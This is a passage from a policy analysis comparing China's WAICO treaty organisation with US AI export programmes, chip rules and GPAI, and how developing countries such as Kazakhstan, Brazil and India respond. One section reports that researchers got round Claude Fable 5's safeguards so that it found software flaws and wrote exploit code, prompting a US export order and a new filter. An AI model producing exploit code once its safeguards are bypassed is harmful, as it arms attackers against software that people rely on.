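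WAICO is not yet a consortium, because its members don't jointly control an AI system, but it could become one. Its Council can set up subsidiary bodies, such as the ethics department that Iran proposed in Beijing and presumably also a body that trained or hosted a model. If 38 members split a training cost of $300–400 million equally, each would owe about $8–10.5 million. Brazil could easily afford that, but for Dominica it would be more than 1% of annual national output. The members would also have to obtain the chips and agree on who could use the model.

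Magliveras thinks WAICO might instead become important as a rule-maker. He suggests that it could adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, and that the UN could hardly ignore them. He seems to conclude this too quickly, because an international organisation can bind its members only as far as its founding treaty allows, and the verbs he reports from Article 3 are soft ones such as "align", "coordinate", "promote" and "encourage". He quotes no article that makes a Council decision on AI rules binding on a member's companies or courts. Guidelines that members adopt voluntarily could still matter, particularly to a small state that has no AI law and wants a text to copy.

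### The Council and its votes

Article 5 gives WAICO two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", which should mean the post moves between regions. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, according to Magliveras, who expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so.

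Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all members attend. It decides by consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus fails, a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

At least two-thirds of the members must attend for a quorum, and a proposal passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast for or against it are in favour. With 38 members, the quorum is 26. If exactly 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 votes pass a proposal, which is fewer than half of the members. If all 38 attend and vote, it takes 26 votes to pass a proposal and 13 to block it.

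| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes to pass if every member votes | Votes to block if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Two of these results differ from Magliveras's. With the 29 original signatories, a two-thirds majority of the 20-member quorum would take 14 votes, not the 13 he calculates, because 13 is only 65% of 20. With three members, the quorum would be two, and if both voted, both would have to agree. A single vote could decide, as he warns, only if one of them abstained, because "present and voting" normally leaves abstainers out of the count.

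Abstentions reduce the number of votes needed in a larger Council too. If 26 of the 38 members attended and 14 of them abstained, only 12 votes would count and eight would be enough. Governments that want to offend neither side, such as those hedging between China and the United States, often abstain.

A government that cares how WAICO runs has some reason to ratify early. Magliveras expects the Council to start work with only three members if that is all it has, so the states that ratify first will take the first decisions. Those could include the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of members' dues. If China, Russia and one other state made up the whole Council, China and Russia would have exactly two-thirds of the votes and could overrule the third state whenever consensus failed. States that joined later could reopen the early decisions only with a two-thirds majority.

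China has a reason not to press this advantage. It would be hard to persuade the other 36 governments, which China plainly wants as members, to accept an organisation whose rules came from only two. Magliveras considers a very small Council a danger to the whole project because it would make WAICO little more than a bilateral arrangement.

In a full Council, China would have no veto. It would need 12 other members to block a proposal if everyone voted, and 25 others to pass one. Developing countries would have a large majority and could outvote China on anything, but it is less clear what they would gain. Suppose they voted for a programme to give every member free computing power. China, which has most of the AI that WAICO could distribute, could refuse to fund it, and nothing that Magliveras reports would oblige China or its companies to supply the machines.

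China will probably exert its influence in less visible ways. WAICO's permanent headquarters will be in Shanghai, and China keeps the treaty records. SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership. Whoever runs the Secretariat will draft the papers that the Council discusses and manage projects between annual sessions, so the choice of its head may matter more than most votes.

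### Money, admission and withdrawal

Under Article 9, members will pay annual dues, which the Council will set using each state's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. According to Magliveras, the UPU has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. In a class system, each state pays for the number of units assigned to its class, and the price of a unit is the budget divided by the total number of units.

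In a hypothetical case, one member is in a class that contributes 50 units, seven members contribute 10 units each, ten contribute 3 each, and twenty contribute half a unit each, for a total of 160 units. With a budget of $16 million, each unit is $100,000. The largest contributor therefore owes $5 million, about 31% of the budget, and each of the smallest owes $50,000.

Magliveras finds the choice of the UPU puzzling. Convenience may explain it, since nearly every state already has a UPU class, which WAICO can use instead of negotiating a new scale. The choice may also suit China, which produces well over half of the members' combined output but would probably pay a smaller share than that under a scale with only a few steps. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay, so the final scale could differ.

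Dues are only one source of income. The Council may accept money or help from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and others. Magliveras takes "governments" to mean those of non-members. A contribution must not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes. That would rule out a gift on condition that WAICO drop its safety work, but subtler problems could still arise. For example, a cloud company might donate computing time to the Secretariat and then offer its services to members on the matching platform. The gift would serve WAICO's stated purposes while also promoting the donor to 38 potential customers.

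The third source is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras reads as allowing WAICO to sell services to members and non-members. An organisation that needs this income might favour projects that bring in revenue over those its poorest members need. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the dues. If they are small, most of WAICO's practical work will need either paying customers or voluntary contributions, and China is the obvious contributor.

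Joining has few other drawbacks. Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, although the Council must approve each application. According to SESEC, the Council may also admit non-members and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so a cautious government could watch for a year or two before deciding. Under Article 17, a member must give at least one year's written notice to leave, and it still owes any dues it agreed to pay. Magliveras mentions no clause that stops a member from buying American models or joining other bodies, and some signatories also belong to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which now operates jointly with the OECD.

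Magliveras doubts that Western states will ever join, partly because some of them, such as the EU's members, already have binding AI rules. Those rules can't be the whole reason, because an EU country could keep its AI law and still belong to an organisation whose main tools are training, matchmaking and voluntary coordination. Distrust of a body that China created and hosts is a simpler explanation.

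### What the organisation is for

Xi described WAICO as an answer to a call from the Global South, KBC reported. The foreign ministry describes its approach as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". On 9 November Guo promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and invited more countries to join. At the July conference, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in global AI. WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN, but it follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

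The Chinese account reflects real demand, since 37 other governments chose to sign. But the organization requires very little of them, and the account doesn't explain why China needed a new treaty when it was already running workshops and sharing its weather-warning system without one.

One explanation is that China wants a caucus, a group of states that agree on a position before entering a larger forum. In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Carnegie Endowment, May 2026), Basu suggests that China will use WAICO to carry positions into UN discussions. The treaty gives this some support, because one of WAICO's functions is to promote convergence with the UN process. The timing also fits, since the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026, the month the treaty was signed.

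Thirty-eight states are about a fifth of the UN's membership, enough to be noticed in a debate but far too few to win a vote. China had 143 co-sponsors for its 2024 resolution on capacity building without a treaty organisation. WAICO would add something if its members took the same position on contested questions, such as whether export controls on chips are legitimate. Iran would presumably be glad to, since Ghaebi's warning in Beijing about "unilateral coercive measures" uses a phrase from Xi's 2023 Initiative. Brazil, Kenya and Serbia are much less certain to do so, and the agreement they signed does not commit them to it.

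Blablová, another analyst, sees WAICO as a common label for existing bilateral projects. On this reading, China would keep making deals with one country at a time but present them as the work of an international organisation. For example, a training course for Ethiopian officials would become a WAICO course with the same teachers and funder. SESEC similarly compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to countries adopting Chinese standards in practice.

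Members could adopt Chinese standards without a vote. If the projects on the platform mostly ran on Chinese cloud services and used Chinese data formats, compatible systems would be cheaper for a member to buy next. After a few such purchases, a ministry could be using Chinese standards without having decided to adopt them.

According to Magliveras, the Russian analyst Sytnik instead connects WAICO to BRICS, suggesting that it is an offshoot of that group and its 2025 statement on AI governance. The membership fits this only loosely, since India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but are not on SESEC's list, and most countries on it are outside BRICS.

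WAICO could be both a caucus and a container, and China may want both. If it is mainly a caucus, its members should start to submit joint texts at the UN and vote together more often than they did before July 2026. If it is a container, its projects should look much like the earlier ones, with contracts between China and single countries and funds that never pass through the Secretariat. Neither would do much for a member that wanted secure access to a frontier model. A first budget with its own money for computing power, and a Council that decided which members got it, would be better evidence that WAICO had become more than either.

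## What the United States and its allies offer

The United States sells most of what it offers developing countries. A government can subscribe to an American company's model, buy a package of hardware and software that US diplomats promote, or let American companies build data centres on its territory. US allies pay for some training. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) gives its members a vote, but it has no more control over a frontier model than WAICO does. The best American models are ahead of the Chinese ones, but the US government can cut off foreigners' access to American models, as it did in June 2026.

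American official documents from late 2026 use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". An executive order changed the term, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An "SI partnership" is therefore a deal about today's chips and software, not a superhuman advisor.

### From aid to export packages

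In September 2024 the US State Department and eight American technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with more than $100 million for computing credits, training and local datasets. It was the nearest American equivalent to China's capacity-building plans, which had no sum of money attached. The next administration focused on exports instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning everything from the chips to the finished application.

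The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) explains how companies put a package together. A group of companies has to cover five layers:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for the models;
- applications for a particular job, such as running a hospital or a tax office.

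The programme calls each group a consortium, but its members only sell together and don't share control of an AI system. An American company must lead the group, and American content should make up at least 51% of the hardware by value. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or be majority-owned by owners based in one. For example, a group couldn't use a firm in Accra to install its software if a Chinese company owned 60% of that firm.

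Similar rules apply to the model. An American company may build a package around a foreign open-weight model, but not a Chinese one, which rules out many of the best free models. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model or most of the hardware, but only for its home country. For example, an Indian company's model could go into a package for India but not one for Kenya. A package may also include training.

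A group that Commerce selects may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but neither a licence nor a loan is guaranteed. The International Trade Administration lets applicants request direct loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance, among other help. A loan spreads the cost of a package without reducing it. In a hypothetical case, a ministry that borrowed $40 million at 6% for ten years would pay about $5.4 million a year, and would probably still be paying for the first chips after it had replaced them.

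Applicants must describe the foreign competition in their target markets. The Commerce Department considers a proposal stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. A government that wants Washington's attention therefore has some reason to keep a Chinese offer open. The case for a proposal is weaker when it would serve a poor country that no Chinese supplier is pursuing.

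Companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Officials had expected a third as many and worried that they had too few staff for the work, IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported. In November, Commerce selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

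One of the 19 is Salesforce, an American business-software company. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that its package consists of AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, using its cloud service on US infrastructure. US commercial diplomats show the selected packages to foreign buyers, but nobody has to buy one yet. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal, supplying only the layers the buyer needs. That should suit small countries better, since few want to buy five layers at once.

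Since May 2025, OpenAI's own scheme, OpenAI for Countries, has offered to help governments build local data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services. Partner governments share the cost and invest in Stargate, OpenAI's wider data-centre project. These terms suit rich states far better than poor ones, and the first partner was the United Arab Emirates.

### Chips and who may use them

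The largest American offers of computing power have gone to the Gulf. On 23 November 2026 the US government agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 are for American-run data centres in Qatar. The deal restricts who can enter the sites or log in remotely, and requires identity checks on customers and continuing American monitoring.

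The chips are worth tens of billions of dollars. The U.S. Department of Commerce also links the deal to a 2025 economic partnership that it values at $1.2 trillion or more, which includes Qatari investment in the United States. Qatar's income is far above the threshold for a developing country, and very few countries below it could pay a comparable price.

A new American export rule came into force four days before the Qatar deal. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on to banned users. All except Singapore are developing countries, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil have signed the WAICO agreement. The rule doesn't look like a punishment for signing, because it covers Singapore and Thailand, which haven't signed, and omits most of WAICO's other founders.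 Shipments to the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence unless only preapproved entities take part, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

In the five listed countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if they file reports. A Brazilian cloud company needs a licence for chips that Microsoft could install in Brazil without one. As with the Qatar deal, this would likely bring more computing power into the country, but under an American operator. A Brazilian ministry could benefit, because its data would stay in Brazil and answers would arrive faster. But if the US government ordered the operator to close the ministry's account, the operator would have to obey.

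The rule also requires any data centre that uses American chips, wherever it is, to get an American licence if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places. That is roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre in Nairobi with 2,000 H100s, for example, would need a licence to rent 800 of them to a Chinese cloud company.

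National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already in place can also need a new authorisation if their use changes in this way. Owning chips is therefore a little less secure than before. This part of the rule does not affect a state that uses its chips for its own hospitals, but a state that hopes to pay for a data centre by renting out spare capacity has lost some possible customers. China also loses a way to supply developing countries with computing power, since its cloud companies can no longer freely rent large numbers of American chips abroad.

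The Bureau of Industry and Security fears that China and other rivals could use rented chips to develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. The concern is reasonable, because a ban on selling chips to Chinese companies achieves little if they can rent the same chips in Malaysia. But part of the burden falls on other countries, whose data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

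The rule does help some buyers by formally abolishing the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, although the government never enforced it. Buyers outside the listed countries and some older restricted groups now need no licence merely because of their location.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of states it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. Membership doesn't entitle a state to chips or models. A developing country with lithium or rare earths has much more to bargain with in the group than one that only wants to use AI.

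### Training and a seat in GPAI

US allies offer more training than chips. Japan promised in August 2025 to train 30,000 people in AI across Africa over three years. That is 10,000 a year for one continent, compared with the 1,000 a year that Xi promised all developing countries in 2026. The comparison may overstate Japan's offer, because neither figure accounts for the length of the courses. In 2023, Britain announced an £80 million programme with Canada and other funders, with much of the work in Africa. The European Union pays for digital projects through Global Gateway, its overseas infrastructure programme, so its spending on AI is hard to separate from its spending on cables.

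GPAI began in 2020 as a forum for governments, mostly of rich democracies, to work together on AI policy. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mainly high-income economies. Under the plan that GPAI (2024) sent to its ministers, every country in either body became an equal member of the new partnership. That made 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part.

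Another country can join only by consensus of the existing members, and it must commit to the values in the OECD's Recommendation on AI, normally by adhering to that text, which it probably had no part in writing. A single member can therefore keep an applicant out, whereas in WAICO that would take 13 of the 38 members, if all of them voted. Countries that don't join can attend as observers if the members agree.

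GPAI decides by consensus, so even a small member can hold up a decision by itself. Senegal, which like Brazil and Serbia has joined GPAI and signed the WAICO agreement, has that power in GPAI, whereas the other members of WAICO could outvote it. But GPAI's members decide on reports, guidance, new members and their own budget, so membership gives Senegal no say over what OpenAI sells or who gets access to Anthropic's models.

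### Claude Fable 5 and the June 2026 order

A developing country can use a frontier model without an export package. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens of input to Claude Fable 5 and $50 per million tokens of output, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. A ministry that asked it a million questions a year, each with 2,000 tokens of background and a 500-token answer, would pay $45,000. The same work would cost $2,500 on an open-weight model at $1 per million tokens, but most governments could afford $45,000 for a system that gave noticeably better answers.

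The ministry also has to accept that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from an internal tool because this conflicted with Microsoft's own rule against data retention. A foreign ministry preparing for trade talks with the United States might object more strongly than Microsoft did.

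Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. The export-control order against foreign users came three days later and applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

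The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from getting American help finding such flaws when they could still get it from China.

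Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details that could be used to check the company's account. A short halt while experts investigated would have been reasonable, because officials had learned that someone could get past the safeguards on a very capable system, and they may not have known at first how much the method allowed. Treating users differently by nationality is harder to justify, because the same method works just as well for an American criminal.

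To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the US government early access to future models, prompt reports of serious misuse, and computing power for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic's account of the talks mentions US agencies and American companies but no foreign government, although the order targeted foreign users.

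On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, ending a standoff that had lasted 18 days according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The suspension did limited damage because customers had used the model for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a ministry could have moved its work to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening.

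Losing a model that a tax office had relied on for two years would be much worse. Eighteen days is about 5% of a year, while a promise of 99.9% availability permits only about nine hours of downtime a year. If the model were a superhuman advisor, there might be no comparable model to switch to, and the loss could come during a negotiation.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. One case is too few to estimate the yearly risk of a cut-off. But the government was willing to intervene with more than one company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

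The November chip rule removed a general control on exporting model weights, but that probably doesn't make another suspension much less likely. The June order was a directive to one company about two models, and dropping a general rule that nobody had enforced doesn't obviously prevent another directive. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would also help foreign customers, who would know in advance what could trigger a cut-off.

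### Models for selected partners

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, from ordinary customers and offered them only to members of Project Glasswing, trusted organisations that use the models to find and repair weaknesses in important software. By late May 2026 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, according to InfoQ. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible problems, 6,202 of which it rated as serious.

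These numbers are the best argument for restricting access. An attacker with the same model could find the same flaws, so it makes sense to let defenders go first. Outsiders also benefit, because a repair to a widely used open-source program protects a ministry in Lusaka as much as a bank in New York, as long as the ministry installs it. But nobody in the programme is likely to check the software that Zambia's tax authority wrote for itself. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the weakness was, which puts anyone slow to update at greater risk.

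In early June the programme grew to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek. These figures don't show whether any of the organisations are in developing countries. Even if a bank in São Paulo were a member, Brazil would still count as excluded, because its government would have neither dependable use of Mythos 5 nor a vote on who gets it.

Foreign members are also in a weaker position than American ones. After the June order suspended Mythos 5, the US government allowed a set of American organisations to regain access on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still discussing access for the other partners, including the foreign ones.

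OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. This doesn't affect most work in a developing country, since a ministry will never need those abilities to draft letters or sort benefit claims. But the people who defend the country's networks must use weaker tools than the best-equipped defenders have and wait for others to make repairs.

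### The American and Chinese offers compared

| Offer | What it gives | Who can withdraw it | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models on general sale | Use of frontier models | The company or the US government, within hours | Payment, and for Fable 5 acceptance of 30-day data retention |
| American models for selected partners | Use of the strongest cyber tools | The company or the US government | Vetting, and use for defence |
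| American export packages | A full system, from chips to applications | The suppliers, under the contract; the US government, through licences | Payment, and no Chinese partners in the package |
| American chips | Computing power inside the country | The US government, for new chips and some changes of use | Payment, and in some cases security measures and checks on customers |
| Allied training | Skills | The funders, for future places | Little that is formal |
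| GPAI | A vote in a body that works by consensus | The other members, by changing the rules or ignoring the body | Commitment to the OECD Recommendation |
| Chinese open-weight models | Weights to copy and alter | Nobody, for copies in hand; the developer, for later versions | Usually only the terms of the licence |
| Chinese training | 5,000 places over five years | China, for unfilled places | Little that is formal |
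| MAZU | Weather warnings through a cloud service | Whoever runs the cloud service | Little that is formal |
| WAICO | A vote on its programmes and budget | The other members, by changing the rules or ignoring the body | Annual dues |

China has promised no definite amount of computing power, so it offers no counterpart to the chip deals. It is also harder to see what China expects in return for its help. A government that accepts Chinese training may feel some pressure to support China's position on export controls at the UN. By contrast, an American supplier sends an invoice, and the US government writes its conditions into a licence. These explicit terms are an advantage for a government that worries about hidden obligations.

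A country can also combine the two offers. The exports programme restricts what companies put into a package but doesn't stop a buyer from downloading something else later, although a particular chip licence might. A ministry could run a DeepSeek model on American servers for everyday work and pay for Fable 5 for its hardest questions. If Washington suspended Fable 5 again, the ministry would get worse answers to those questions, but its everyday work would continue.

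## How developing countries have answered

Developing countries that have signed the WAICO agreement still deal with the United States and its allies. Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Kenya have all signed, and each has also received investment, technology or a seat in an international body from the United States or its allies. India did not join, but some Indian companies build on Chinese models. Many of these governments also support UN bodies and regional projects that neither China nor the United States controls.

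### Membership on both sides

Three members of GPAI, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, have also signed the WAICO agreement. That number has not changed since the first signing, because none of the eight states that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named as signing at the end of July belongs to GPAI. It would rise to four if the unnamed 38th founding member also belongs to GPAI.

Only three of the 38 signatories belong to GPAI, but few GPAI members were ever likely to sign. Of GPAI's 44 member countries, 38 belong to the OECD, and none of those is among the 37 known signatories. Three of the other six signed.

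The table adds two more groups: Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains, and BRICS, which includes China and Russia.

| Country | WAICO agreement | GPAI | Pax Silica | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Signed | Member | No | Member |
| Senegal | Signed | Member | No | No |
| Serbia | Signed | Member | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Signed | No | Signed | Partner |
| Indonesia | Signed | No | No | Member |
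| Kenya | Signed | No | No | No |
| India | Not signed | Member | Signed | Member |

### Kazakhstan and the American letter

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration and a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026) counts 25 signatories of Pax Silica and finds none besides Kazakhstan that has also joined WAICO.

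Kazakhstan's government hoped for investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing from the American side, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. In Shanghai, President Tokayev said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. He also proposed Kazakhstan's capital, Astana, as WAICO's regional centre, according to ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*. These aims hardly conflict, since a country can take American investment and still host an office of a Chinese-led organisation.

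American officials still saw a conflict. In August, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. According to the draft, a place in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not mention China, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether the wording would change.

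Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both objected to US pressure over AI development, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement but also wants more AI cooperation with the United States. China's foreign ministry replied that countries have the right to choose their own partners and AI models, according to Sajid's *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry* (2026). In October, RUSI still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both groups.

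Kazakhstan has an unusual advantage in this dispute because it has critical minerals that the United States wants. If Pax Silica expelled it, the group would lose one of the potential suppliers it exists to bring in. The threat of expulsion is also fairly mild, because members get access to shared investment projects but no right to chips. A threat to refuse chip licences would be much more serious, and harder for a country without minerals to resist.

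### Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya

Brazil signed the WAICO agreement while its government was advancing an AI bill modelled on the European Union's risk-based law. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) interprets this as a way to keep options open with China, the United States and Europe. The newspaper adds that founding members usually help shape an organisation's early rules. However, Brazil will get a vote on WAICO's rules only after it ratifies the agreement.

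Brazil gets its hardware from Western companies. A public research laboratory owns the national supercomputer, Santos Dumont, but the American company Nvidia and the European company Eviden supply advanced chips and technical support, according to Sharma and Munga's *South-South AI Collaboration* (2026). The state controls today's computing power because it decides which researchers may use the machine, but an upgrade would still depend on foreign companies and, for American chips, on US export rules.

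Indonesia calls its foreign policy "free and active", meaning that it joins no bloc and deals with everyone. It signed the WAICO agreement on the first day and has been a full member of BRICS since January 2025. Microsoft committed in April 2024 to invest $1.7 billion in cloud and AI services in Indonesia. In August 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked for strong support for WAICO on a visit to Jakarta, according to Sajid. His request suggests that Indonesia's signature had not settled how much it would do for the organisation.

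In Kenya, Chinese loans and the Chinese company Huawei helped to build a government data centre at Konza, south of Nairobi. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data-centre project in the country in 2024. Kenya also became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a small group on testing advanced models that the United States launched in November 2024. It was already a member when it signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya's national AI strategy, published in 2025, aims to make the country a regional leader in AI research and to build up local data and infrastructure. China and the United States could both help with these aims, at least in principle.

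Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation, that Kenya and Ethiopia owed China so much for infrastructure that they "had little choice" but to sign. Debt may well have mattered, but it can't be enough on its own, because Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and is not among the known signatories. Ludovika also finds it surprising that only 10 of 55 African states signed on the first day. Three more had followed by the end of July, leaving about three-quarters of the continent outside. Some of those governments may distrust China, and others may be waiting to see whether WAICO has a budget.

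### India

India sent mid-ranking officials to the Shanghai conference but did not sign. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World, 2026) reports that India was the only original BRICS member to stay out, and attributes the decision to worries about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries. *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (Outlook Business, 2026) gives a similar account and adds that, by staying out, India loses a seat in discussions with other developing countries.

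Ludovika suggests two other reasons why India didn't sign, that Pakistan was joining and that India prefers to follow European regulation. Neither is very convincing, because India and Pakistan are already both members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and Brazil signed even though it is writing a European-style law. A better supporting reason is that India had joined Pax Silica in February. If it had signed in July, it would have faced the same American pressure as Kazakhstan, with more American technology at stake.

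India made its own bid for leadership at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. The declaration supports a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources and a shared collection of AI applications that other countries can copy. Unlike WAICO, the summit created no treaty, council or dues. Governments could support the declaration without offending anyone, which probably explains why so many did and why it committed them to so little.

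Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told the summit that the United States wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", starting with American chips.

India also has a working scheme for sharing scarce computing power. As Sharma and Munga describe it, private companies own and run about 18,000 AI chips, while the government pays for access and decides who gets it and at what price. Researchers and start-ups get subsidies of up to 40%, and start-ups that build foundational models pay nothing. In return, firms give the state a stake of roughly 2–4%. The 18,000 chips are about 6% of the number the US government agreed to let Qatar buy. A poorer country couldn't copy the scheme alone, because it would lack India's budget and bargaining power, but several countries might run one together.

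The Indian government declined to join WAICO, but some Indian companies still use Chinese AI. According to India's World, some start-ups begin on American frontier models and then move to Chinese open-weight ones to save money.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research on AI's risks and benefits each year but make no policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Tehran Times, *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*), just over a week before the signing in Shanghai.

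Consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation argued that the UN should not govern AI. Most US allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia, so developing countries could support the panel without choosing between China and Europe. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, although absence often means only that a small mission had nobody free.

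A government gives up almost nothing by supporting a panel that cannot make rules. The vote is good evidence that most states want a shared source of advice about AI, but not that they would let it limit what they do.

Iran's proposals at the Dialogue included a regional AI academy, a joint fund for start-ups, a free zone for AI businesses, and rules to deter destructive military use of AI against civilians. Iran later took its requests for affordable models and computing power to WAICO's meeting in Beijing. It seems to want to use both forums rather than choose between them.

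Funding is the weakest part of the UN option. At the Delhi summit, António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Split equally among 130 countries, that would be about $23 million each, enough for useful training and some shared hardware but well below the cost of training a frontier model. The $3 billion is also a target for voluntary contributions, so finance ministers can't rely on it, just as they can't rely on the unfunded parts of China's Action Plan.

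### Guterres in Shanghai

Guterres attended the WAICO signing on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and spoke at the conference the next day. He warned that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" before saying that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

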